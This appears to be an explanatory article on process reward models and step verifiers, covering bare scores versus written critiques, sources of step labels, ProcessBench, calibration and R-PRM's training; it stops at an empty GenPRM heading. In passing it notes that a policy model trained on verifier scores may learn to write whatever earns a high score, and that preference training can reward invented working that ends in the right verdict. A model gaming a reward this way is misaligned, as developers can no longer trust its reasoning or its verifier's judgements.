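# Explanations given with verdicts by process reward models and step verifiers

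## What does a step verifier return when it judges a line of reasoning?

A process reward model (PRM), or step verifier, judges each step of a language model's written reasoning. On a hard problem, a language model usually writes intermediate lines before it gives an answer. These lines are its chain of thought, and each line or short paragraph counts as one step. Developers use the verifier's judgements to choose between finished answers, to steer a model while it is still writing, and to train it. Many step verifiers return only a number or a one-word verdict. Others first explain what is right or wrong with the step, then give the verdict.

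Take the equation 3(x − 4) = 18. A policy model, meaning the model whose solution is under judgement, writes three steps:

1. 3x − 4 = 18
2. 3x = 22
3. x = 22/3

The right answer is 10. The mistake is in step 1, which should read 3x − 12 = 18 because the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket. Step 2 is harder to classify because it follows from step 1, which is wrong. Adding 4 to both sides of step 1 gives 3x = 22, as step 2 says. Step 3 follows from step 2 in the same way.

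### Judging answers and judging steps

An outcome reward model judges only the finished solution or its final answer. For the equation it should return one low number, since 22/3 is not 10. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained such a model at OpenAI by sampling solutions from a version of GPT-4 and checking the final answers automatically. A known flaw of this check is that it counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

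A solution can reach the correct final answer and still contain a faulty step. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions with correct final answers and found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (from GSM8K) and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (from Omni-MATH). The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

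A process reward model judges every step, so it also locates the error. Lightman and colleagues argue that a reward model trained only on verdicts on whole solutions has to infer where a wrong solution failed, and that on hard problems nearly every solution contains an error.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest use of these judgements. The policy model writes N solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the final answer comes from the highest-scoring solution. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Selection with their process reward model solved 78.2% of the problems, more than selection with their outcome reward model or a majority vote over the answers.

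Selecting among solutions requires one score for each, and researchers differ on how to compute it from the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores together. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest one, and *DreamPRM-1.5* (Cao and Xie, 2025) takes the average. The choice can change the score substantially. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 when multiplied, but 0.95 under the other two rules.

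In guided search, the policy model drafts several partial solutions, the verifier scores them, and the search drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes versions for mathematics, code and web navigation. *PRISM* (2026), a method for guiding a model's inference, has its verifier grade each step +1, 0 or −1 and give a verdict on the final answer, then combines these into a single score. Higher step grades improve a solution's rank only among solutions with the same final verdict, so an answer the verifier rejected cannot rank above one it accepted.

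Reinforcement learning changes the policy model itself, by making text that earns a reward more likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, so even a long solution yields only one signal. A step reward arrives at the end of each step. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with each kind of reward. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with outcome rewards and to 84.1% with step rewards. On MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with outcome rewards and to 33.0% with step rewards.

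In these forms, selection, search and training use only numbers, which is probably why the early step verifiers gave no explanations.

### A number, a token or an explanation

The most direct way to get a number from a language model is to replace its last layer, the head, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the head with two linear layers that output a single value, which they trained at the last token of each step. The resulting verifier cannot write text because it no longer scores tokens.

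Lightman and colleagues kept the language model's usual output head and trained the model to predict one token after each step, marking the step as positive, negative or neutral. Wang and colleagues did much the same with two special tokens, for "has potential" and "no potential".

Even a one-word verdict carries a number. Before a language model prints a token, it assigns each candidate a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. To get a step score, developers keep only the logits q of the two verdict words and compute the probability of "correct":

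$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{q_{\text{correct}}} + e^{q_{\text{incorrect}}}}$$

Suppose that after step 1 of the equation the logit is 0.4 for "correct" and 2.6 for "incorrect". Then r = 1.49 / (1.49 + 13.46), or about 0.10. The formula is equivalent to applying a sigmoid to the difference between the two logits, and a sigmoid is also what usually turns a classification head's output into a score between 0 and 1. A program that uses the verifier's score therefore gets the same kind of number from the single token as from a purpose-built head.

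Sometimes a developer has only a yes-or-no decision, without a probability. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers reasoning about images, handles both kinds of output. Its method takes a probability u from a trained verifier and rescales it to 2u − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. When a prompted outside model such as GPT or Gemini supplies a yes-or-no decision instead, the method converts it to −1 or 1.

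An explaining verifier generates a critique of the step before judging it. The formula for r can stay the same, but the probability of "correct" now depends on the critique, so two runs with different critiques can give the same step different scores.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng et al.) reproduces a critique by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from 2024, of a solution that relied on the false claim that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ). A reader can check each step of the critique, which substitutes θ = 30°, shows that cos 150° has the opposite sign from cos 30°, gives the correct identity, and identifies the paragraph containing the claim as the earliest error.

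For the equation, the three formats might come out as follows (the scores and wording are invented):

| Step | Number from a head | Single token | Explanation, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 4 = 18 | 0.10 | − | The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the left side should be 3x − 12. Incorrect. |
| 3x = 22 | 0.07 | − | Adding 4 to both sides is valid, but the line above is already wrong. Incorrect. |
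| x = 22/3 | 0.05 | − | Dividing by 3 is valid, but the value inherits the error from the first line. Incorrect. |

The names used in the literature do not reliably indicate which of these formats a verifier returns. Cao and Xie call their DreamPRM-1.5 verifier, which judges solutions to problems with images, a "generative reward model". According to the prompt in their appendix, the verifier receives the steps one at a time and must answer + if the solution is correct so far and − if it detects any problem. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not provide any additional explanations, comments, or justifications." The step score is the probability of the + token.

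DreamPRM-1.5 generates one character per step and no explanation. The survey of process reward models by Zheng and colleagues reserves "generative" for verifiers that write a critique before they judge, which excludes DreamPRM-1.5. The label alone doesn't establish whether a verifier explains its verdicts, so readers need to check its prompt or output. A verifier can still be useful without giving explanations. With eight candidate answers per question, selection by DreamPRM-1.5 raised GPT-5-mini's score from 80.0% to 84.6% on the validation set of MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images.

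The prompt's wording also determines the label for step 2 of the equation. The verifier must judge whether the whole solution is correct so far, so 3x = 22 gets a −. If it had to judge whether the step follows from the previous line, 3x = 22 would get a +. Both readings are defensible, which is why Zheng and colleagues treat the correctness of steps after a first error as ambiguous. Most researchers avoid the question. Lightman and colleagues supervised their model only up to the first incorrect step, and Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after it.

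### Where the step labels come from

Training a step verifier requires many reasoning steps with known verdicts. Getting reliable verdicts without exhaustive human work is still the central challenge for process reward models, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

Human annotators supplied the first large collection of step labels. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. The labels do not record which rule a step broke. The training set has about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, and to qualify they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening set. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step in each solution. Most of the solutions in this phase reached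 a wrong answer but scored well with the verifier then in use, because the researchers expected such solutions to be the most useful for training.

To label steps without annotators, Wang and colleagues defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They estimated that potential by repeated sampling, so the result is called a Monte Carlo label. A language model called the "completer" takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it N times (eight in their experiments). A soft label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

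In the equation example, the completer might continue eight times from 3x − 4 = 18. Seven runs might carry on to 22/3, while one goes back to the original equation, fixes the bracket and gets 10. Step 1 would then have a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1, "correct", even though the step is plainly false.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing process reward models with value models. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, which is what Monte Carlo labels estimate. The labels also depend on the model that completes the solution, since a strong model can reach the right answer after a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. Sampling the completions takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for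 Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual way to reduce this, a binary search for the first error that tests a step in the middle of the solution and then searches only the half that must contain the error.

A stronger language model can also label the steps. Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to check each step in 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on such labels learns the labelling model's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from Lean, a system that checks formal proofs mechanically, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. The source of the labels and the format of the output are separate choices. Verifiers that explain their verdicts, such as *StepWiser* (2025), also learn from labels based on final answers.

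### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, is the test that recurs throughout this literature. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. Each solution started with three annotators, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed, so the benchmark leans towards errors on which experts can agree.

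On ProcessBench, a verifier has to return the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. For the equation, the only correct answer is step 1, so the verifier doesn't need to judge step 2. A verifier that outputs only scores needs a cut-off to turn them into a position. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5, so the first step that scores below 0.5 is the predicted error, and a solution with no such step counts as correct. For some verifiers, Zheng and colleagues instead chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, so a score-only verifier's ProcessBench result depends partly on how the cut-off was chosen.

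The ProcessBench score, which papers call F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A verifier with 50% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones gets

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 + 0.9} \approx 0.64,$$

or 64%, where a plain average would give 70%. The harmonic mean punishes lopsidedness. A verifier that approves everything gets 100% on sound solutions, 0% on flawed ones and a score of 0. Something close to that occurs in practice: a verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd labels passed 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, found the first error in 4.0% of the flawed ones, and scored 7.7%.

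The same researchers compared the label sources by training a score-only verifier on labels from each. The best-of-8 column shows average accuracy over seven test sets when the verifier picks one of eight solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |
| Stronger model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
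| Monte Carlo, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo, Wang and colleagues' data | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |

The human labels come from different solutions and resemble the benchmark's annotations more than the other labels do, which may explain some of their lead. The judge and the larger Monte Carlo set label the same 860,000 solutions, so they can be compared more directly, and the verifier trained on the judge's labels scores 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data, the resulting verifier roughly matched the one trained on the judge's labels.

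The four verifiers' best-of-8 accuracies are within 1.6 points of each other, and a plain majority vote beats them all at 66.2%. A verifier can be passable at picking final answers and still be poor at finding errors, so anyone who claims that one verifier is "better" needs to name the test.

ProcessBench grades only which step a critique identifies as wrong. A critique that identifies step 1 of the equation because the 18 "should be 16" gets the same credit as one that identifies step 1 because of the bracket.

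## What does a score without a reason hide from developers and users?

Suppose a verifier gives a step a score of 0.10. A search program can drop the step based on that score alone. The score is much less useful to someone who wants to repair the solution or check whether the verifier is right, because very different situations can produce the same score.

### Different faults behind one number

Most obviously, a score without a reason hides the kind of error. "7 × 8 = 54" is an arithmetic error, going from x² = 9 to x = 3 loses a solution, and dividing both sides by x ignores the case where x is zero. Each needs a different fix. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for step verifiers, labels steps with specific error types, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists under the headings of simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A redundant step can count as a fault even if everything in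 it is true, and a low score alone would not distinguish it from a false step.

The score also doesn't show how much damage an error does. A step scored 0.10 may contain a wrong value that no later line uses, or an unjustified assumption on which the rest of the solution depends, so the score gives no basis for choosing between editing that step and rewriting everything after it. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into a logic program and has a solver check it. For each failed step, it returns an error label, evidence such as a counterexample, and the scope of the fault. The policy model edits only that step if the fault is local, and rewrites the solution from the earliest failing step onward if the fault spreads.

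In the 3(x − 4) = 18 example, the invented scores fell from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05, although only the first step contained a new mistake. Someone who saw only the scores might try to fix step 3 first, where the division is valid.

A reward model can also give a low score because the writing is unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small change in wording creates an input that is probably new to the model, so the model has to extrapolate. A correct proof that takes an unusual approach may then score as low as a faulty proof in the usual style.

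A score also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A Monte Carlo label is 0.5 whether one of two sampled completions reaches the right answer or eight of sixteen do. The verifier in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore returns both the usual score and a number describing how concentrated its probability distribution is around that score. This second number supplies the missing information without a written explanation.

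### Correctness, chance of success and progress

Even a verifier that never erred would mislead people who misunderstood what its scores measure. A score can estimate whether a step is correct, how likely the policy model is to reach the right answer from there, or whether the step improved that likelihood. These measures can easily differ. Expanding a factored expression can be valid but lower the chance of success by making the next move harder to find. The bracket mistake in the 3(x − 4) = 18 example still left an estimated one-in-eight chance of success.

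*StepWiser* illustrates the difference with a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and another that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Both pass the "above zero" rule behind hard labels. An alternative divides the chance after the step by the chance before it and passes the step if the ratio exceeds a threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 0.8, three steps come out as follows:

| Chance before | Chance after | "Above zero" rule | Ratio | Ratio rule, threshold 0.8 |
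|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | Pass | 5.0 | Pass |
| 60% | 55% | Pass | 0.92 | Pass |
| 60% | 40% | Pass | 0.67 | Fail |

The ratio rule catches the large fall but still gives the same label to a fivefold improvement and a slight setback. It also accepts a step that raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%, though the solution will still almost certainly fail. Neither rule establishes whether the step is true. The step that lowered the chance from 60% to 40% could be valid but make the solution harder to complete.

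### Noisy labels and right answers with wrong steps

Much of this confusion comes from Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the chance of eventual success rather than whether the step is correct, as Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team stress in their January 2025 study. The estimate is also rough. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the share of successes in eight completions has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Hard labels mark a step as correct if any completion succeeds, so a false step from which the policy model recovers one time in ten has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labeled correct in the training data.

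Zhang and colleagues trained on three million examples with cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 for labelling a step correct, and results on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection got worse as the cut-off rose. This is probably because a high cut-off mislabels correct steps on hard problems, where most completions fail anyway. Soft labels did not help either, and hard labels clearly beat them once the researchers kept only the 1.5 million examples on which a judging model agreed with the Monte Carlo estimate. They think a soft label below 1 on a fully correct step makes it harder for the verifier to tell good steps from bad.

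Solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step are the hardest test of whether a verifier judges the steps at all. Zhang and colleagues took such solutions from ProcessBench and measured how often each verifier located the error. Their averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the Omni-MATH results are the safer guide:

| Verifier | Errors located in 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers |
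|---|---|
| 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 1.2% |
| 7B, human labels from PRM800K | 28.2% |
| 7B, Qwen team's filtered labels | 56.0% |
| 72B, Qwen team's filtered labels | 64.5% |

Even the best of these missed about a third of the errors, so a high score on a solution with the right answer is weak evidence that its steps are correct.

The study also found that four open verifiers, including the original Math-Shepherd model, each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who tune verifiers for best-of-N selection have pushed them towards judging the final answer, as an outcome reward model does. The labels are another possible explanation. A policy model's chance of success settles at 0 or 1 only once it has written the answer, so a verifier that had learned to forecast success perfectly would also give many wrong solutions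 their lowest score at the end. Under either explanation, a developer who looks for the mistake at the lowest-scoring step will often check the last line when the mistake happened earlier.

### What combining the scores removes

Combining the step scores into one number for the whole solution discards more information. Under the minimum rule, a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 ties with one that scores 0.2 on every step, even though only one step in the first is doubtful. Multiplying the scores separates these two solutions but gives other dissimilar solutions nearly the same result. For example, one step at 0.5 and nine at 1.0 give 0.50, while ten steps at 0.93 give 0.48. From the step scores, a reviewer could tell where to start checking the solution with the 0.5 step, but not the one with ten equal scores.

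Whether a rule for combining step scores makes sense depends on what the scores measure. Suppose a policy model has an 80% chance of success after each of five steps. Its chance after the fifth step is still 80%, but multiplying the scores gives 33%, because all five are forecasts of the same event. In line with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum suited those trained on labels from humans or a judging model. Because the scores look the same either way, a developer who downloads a verifier without knowing where its labels came from can easily pick the wrong rule.

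### Reading a score as a probability

People may read a score between 0 and 1 as a probability. That reading is right if the verifier is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of steps that score 0.7 lead to a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's released verifier. They had six language models continue partial solutions many times and compared the success rates with the verifier's scores. The scores were consistently too high, most of all for weak models and hard problems.

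Park and colleagues mainly use expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin. The error was 0.28 on solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to 500 MATH problems, and 0.51 on solutions by a 7B reasoning model to problems from AIME, a harder competition. They replaced the verifier's output layer with one that predicts several points in the likely range of success rates, and trained it on measured success rates. The errors fell to 0.09 and 0.07.

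Some of this overconfidence probably arises because a score can be read as either the probability that a step is correct or the probability that the model will solve the problem. The Qwen team trained its verifier to classify steps as correct or incorrect, using labels that a judging model had confirmed. A weak model can write a correct first step to an AIME problem that it will almost certainly fail to solve. A score of 0.95 for that step is a good estimate of its correctness but greatly overstates the model's chance of solving the problem.

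The misreading becomes costly when a program acts on the number. Park and colleagues used the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)},$$

rounded up. For C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. With the original scores, the method drew about one solution per question out of a permitted 64, because it took nearly every question for an easy one. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the MATH problems, against 47.6% when the verifier chose among all 64. Calibrated scores brought it back to 46.2% with 64% of the samples. They did so with a deliberately low estimate, the tenth percentile of the predicted range, so some of the recovery may be due to caution instead of calibration. On AIME, the calibrated scores called for between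 91% and 100% of the full budget and saved little.

A success forecast also depends on who finishes the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a verifier's error into two parts:

$$r - q_{\text{new}} = (r - q_{\text{train}}) + (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the score r is 0.80, the model that generated the training labels has a 0.75 chance of success (q_train), and the model now being judged has a 0.30 chance (q_new). The total error, r − q_new, is 0.50. Only 0.05 of that is the verifier's own misjudgement (r − q_train). The other 0.45 comes from applying the score to a weaker model (q_train − q_new).

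Qiao and colleagues observed both parts on mathematics problems with images. When the model used to generate the labels also produced the test completions, the errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger on a geometry set held out of training. When a weak 2B model completed the solutions, the scores were too high on average. A correction proposed in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reduced calibration error for most combinations of verifier and policy model, except where the original scores were already well calibrated.

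### What moves the scores

When a verifier gives no written reason, researchers have to infer what affects its score by changing its input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or altered parts of the input to a small open verifier. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Changing the numbers in the question or deleting every step except the final answer changed them much more. In best-of-16 selection over four test sets, the verifier reached 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the policy model with no selection.

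The experiment does not fully support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that such models reward coherence and make little use of the problem. A verifier can recover much of a missing question because solutions often restate it. And a solution whose numbers no longer match the question is wrong, so a good verifier should lower its score sharply. It is more worrying that pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed the scores only moderately, although solutions that already scored badly had little room to fall. At the least, a high score does not establish that the verifier compared the solution with the question.

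A verifier's score can also depend on how a solution is presented. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the presentation of nearly 4,700 solutions but kept their final answers, then rescored them with five verifiers. Confident wording had little effect on the scores. Redundant steps and a different step order had more, and which change had the largest effect varied by verifier. Some sensitivity to order may be reasonable, since human annotators judged the reasoning invalid in about 11% of the reordered solutions they checked. The researchers then removed the solutions flagged as invalid. Even on the unaltered solutions, the correlation between score and correctness ranged from only 0.10 to 0.43.

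### What developers lose and what users lose

A developer mainly loses the ability to debug. Suppose a step that a mathematician considers correct scores 0.10. The training labels may have been wrong, the format may have been unfamiliar, or the verifier may be predicting that the solution will fail because the problem is hard. The step may also contain a mistake that the verifier caught and the mathematician missed. To find out which, the developer has to resample completions, reword the step or search the training data, and repeat this for every puzzling score.

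Labels without reasons are also hard to audit. Zhang and colleagues' filter dropped a solution when the Monte Carlo estimate and the judging model disagreed, without establishing which was wrong. A written reason beside each label would at least let an auditor check a sample by reading. Using scores for training adds another risk, since a policy model may learn to write whatever gets a high score.

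A user has to decide whether to rely on an answer, and a calibrated score can help with that even without an explanation. If nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 turn out right, someone choosing a restaurant tip and someone checking a drug dose can each decide whether those odds are good enough. But calibration doesn't help the user check a particular answer. A student who needs the derivation, or an engineer who will sign off on it, has to know which line to examine and what might be wrong with it.

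Several papers on verifiers that explain their verdicts or are more structured criticize bare scores in their opening pages. *StepWiser* calls current step verifiers "black-box" classifiers. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, describe these verifiers' output as "opaque scalars", and Cui and colleagues object that a scalar gives little guidance for repair. The complaint is plausible, but these papers' comparisons don't isolate the harm caused by bare scores.

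*StepWiser* compares its explaining judge with classifiers on accuracy and usefulness in search and training, but doesn't measure what a developer or user loses when the reasons are missing. Cui and colleagues report better repairs than with answer checking or critiques from a judging model, but neither of those is a step score. Xie and colleagues come closest to measuring a harm. They examined Qwen3-8B's solutions to 1,000 problems and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A single reward for the whole solution therefore credits many bad steps and penalises many good ones, but a score for each step could fix that without any text. In their method, a judge checks each step against written criteria and the results are converted back into numbers, so the policy model never sees a reason.

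To test directly whether reasons help developers find faults, researchers could give two groups of developers the same verdicts, include reasons for only one group, and time how long each group takes to find a fault planted in the verifier's training data.

### The case for bare scores

Most programs that use a verifier don't need a written explanation, because selection, search and filtering all operate on numbers. These programs would have to convert an explanation back into a number to use it.

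Sorting also works despite the calibration errors described above. Park and colleagues note that changing the solutions' scores doesn't affect the ranking as long as their order stays the same. If three solutions to one problem should score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 but instead get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the verifier still picks the right one.

The other argument for giving scores without reasons is that it takes less computation. A verifier with a scoring head reads a solution once and returns a score at the end of every step, so it can score 64 solutions of ten steps each in 64 readings, without generating any text. A verifier that wrote 200 words about each step would produce 128,000 words for the same problem, and a program that only selects the best solution would discard nearly all of them.

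A step verifier can judge well without giving reasons. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which outputs only scores, reached 73.5% on ProcessBench. Among models prompted to act as critics, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times larger, reached 61.2%, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9%. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison doesn't show whether explaining helps, because the small verifier was trained for the task while the critics were only prompted. Still, a verifier that explains its verdicts should have to beat a well-trained scorer, not just a weak one trained on noisy labels.

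## How are verifiers taught to explain from filtered examples?

Verifiers learn to explain from example explanations, which hardly anyone has written by hand. Even PRM800K's human labels do not include reasons. Developers therefore prompt a strong language model to write many explanations for steps whose labels they already know, discard those that end in the wrong verdict, and train another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the rest. This training is ordinary next-token prediction, so the quality of the verifier's explanations depends heavily on which examples pass the filter.

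### Explaining before judging a whole answer

Early verifiers of this kind judged finished answers. At Google DeepMind, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about a solution and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model writes a rationale before it answers:

$$r = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v), \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

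Here x is the problem, y is the solution, and v is the rationale the verifier has just written. Because v varies from run to run, the DeepMind team averaged the score over 32 rationales.

In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for one streaming service and takes two others that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution gives the cost of the pair as $8 and his savings as $42. This applies the discount to $10, but the two services cost $20 together, so the discounted price is $16 and he saves $34. A verdict-only verifier scored the solution 0.999. The explaining verifier identified the $8 as the mistake and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

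The team could have collected training rationales by asking a model to check each solution and keeping the rationales with the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues warn that such rationales are often poor, because a random guess at the verdict is right half the time. Suppose a model works out whether a solution is correct in 40 of 100 attempts and guesses in the other 60. Half of the guesses match the label, so 70 rationales pass the filter, and 30 of those (43%) come from guesses.

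They addressed this by showing the rationale-writing model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a reference solution that reached the right answer. Comparing two solutions is easier than finding a mistake unaided. They left the reference out of the verifier's training input, so the verifier had to learn to check solutions without one. Its rationales still work by comparison, writing out the expected line and comparing it with the line in the solution. If the expected line is wrong, the verifier can mark a correct step as wrong.

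Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, applied a similar idea the same month to reward models that predict which response people will prefer. Their model writes a critique of a response, and an added reward head then scores the response using both the response and the critique. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, Ankner and colleagues report gains over ordinary reward models of 4.65 points with an 8B model and 5.84 points with a 70B model. Neither project trained on labels for individual steps.

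### R-PRM and its five-part analysis

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) applied the method to single steps. Its verifier reads the problem, the earlier steps and the step being judged, then writes an analysis in a fixed order. It first checks the earlier steps for errors, then explains the current step's purpose and which part of the question it addresses. Next, it traces each piece of data in the step to its source, checks that the step is consistent with the earlier ones, and redoes the calculation. The analysis ends with a short conclusion and a "Yes" or "No".

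Different parts of an explanation catch different mistakes. Suppose the first step in solving 3(x − 4) = 18 was 3x − 4 = 18. Tracing the data would not reveal the error, since the 3, the 4 and the 18 all come from the question, but checking the calculation would, because expanding the bracket gives 3x − 12.

In one of She and colleagues' cases, the part on earlier steps matters most. The problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime that is not prime when its digits are reversed. The solution identifies 19 as prime but moves on without reversing it, then settles on 23. Its claims about 23 are all true, but the correct answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. Two verdict-only verifiers gave the step 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM gave it 0.05, with the explanation that the solution had not checked the smaller primes properly.

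For training data, She and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, write four analyses for each case from PRM800K. They kept the analyses whose yes-or-no verdict matched the human label, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the resulting set of about 289,000 examples. The filter is loose because an analysis has to match only one yes-or-no label, so a model that approves everything passes whenever the step is correct.

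Next, they put the failed analyses to use. Direct preference optimization is a training method that takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. She and colleagues built 269,000 pairs, each with one analysis that matched the label, Yʷ, and one that did not, Yˡ. For a single pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(Y^w) - g(Y^l)]\big), \qquad g(Y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(Y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid x)}$$

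Here π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and x is the input. g(Y) measures how much more likely the text Y is under π_θ than under π_ref. The loss falls as g for the matching analysis rises relative to g for the other one, and β sets the weight of that difference.

The final word of each analysis, its verdict, determines which analysis is preferred, but the loss applies to every word. Training therefore favours invented working that ends in the right verdict over sound working that ends in the wrong one.

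Preference training raised the ProcessBench score from 65.2% to 70.4%, but it also made the verifier more suspicious. The first two columns below cover the Omni-MATH part of the benchmark, and all four verifiers have 7 billion parameters:

| Verifier | Flawed solutions with first error located | Sound solutions passed | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, PRM800K labels | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5% |
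| R-PRM, imitation only | 40.1% | 75.5% | 65.2% |
| R-PRM, with preference training | 55.5% | 65.6% | 70.4% |
| Verdict-only, Qwen team's filtered labels | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5% |

She et al. list the first verifier at 58.5%, but its scores on the four parts of the benchmark average 56.5%, the figure the Qwen team published. R-PRM's lead over a verdict-only verifier trained on the same human labels is therefore about 14 points, larger than the 11.9 points they claim. But the Qwen team's verifier, in the last row, finds as many errors on Omni-MATH as R-PRM without writing anything, and it rejects only 17% of the sound solutions, compared with 34% for R-PRM.

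On PRMBench, R-PRM scored 66.8%, compared with 58.3% for the verdict-only verifier trained on PRM800K. Most of that difference may come from the cut-off. Both verifiers used 0.5, but She et al. found that the verdict-only verifier would have scored 8.2 points higher at its best cut-off, nearly closing the gap. However, choosing a cut-off on the test itself inflates a verifier's score. R-PRM's results hardly change with the cut-off, so a developer doesn't have to tune the cut-off for each new set of problems.

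R-PRM writes ten analyses of each step by default and averages their probabilities of "Yes". Going from two analyses to four raised its ProcessBench score from 62.8% to 67.6%, so a single analysis is considerably less reliable than the headline figures suggest. In another of the paper's examples, a step simplifies the cube root of (12t)² to 12t^(2/3), although the 12 should also carry the exponent 2/3. The printed analysis explains this error correctly, but the step's score was 0.30. If that is an average over ten analyses, probably about three of them accepted the step, and a user shown one of those would have read a justification for an incorrect step.

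R-PRM also improved the choice of answers, but by less. When it picked one of eight solutions, average accuracy over six mathematics sets was 49.6%, against 48.0% for both a majority vote and the Qwen team's verifier. When it guided the solution step by step, average accuracy was 49.4%, against 46.8%. Most of that 2.6-point difference comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which R-PRM's guidance led to four more correct answers.

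### GenPRM and explanations with code

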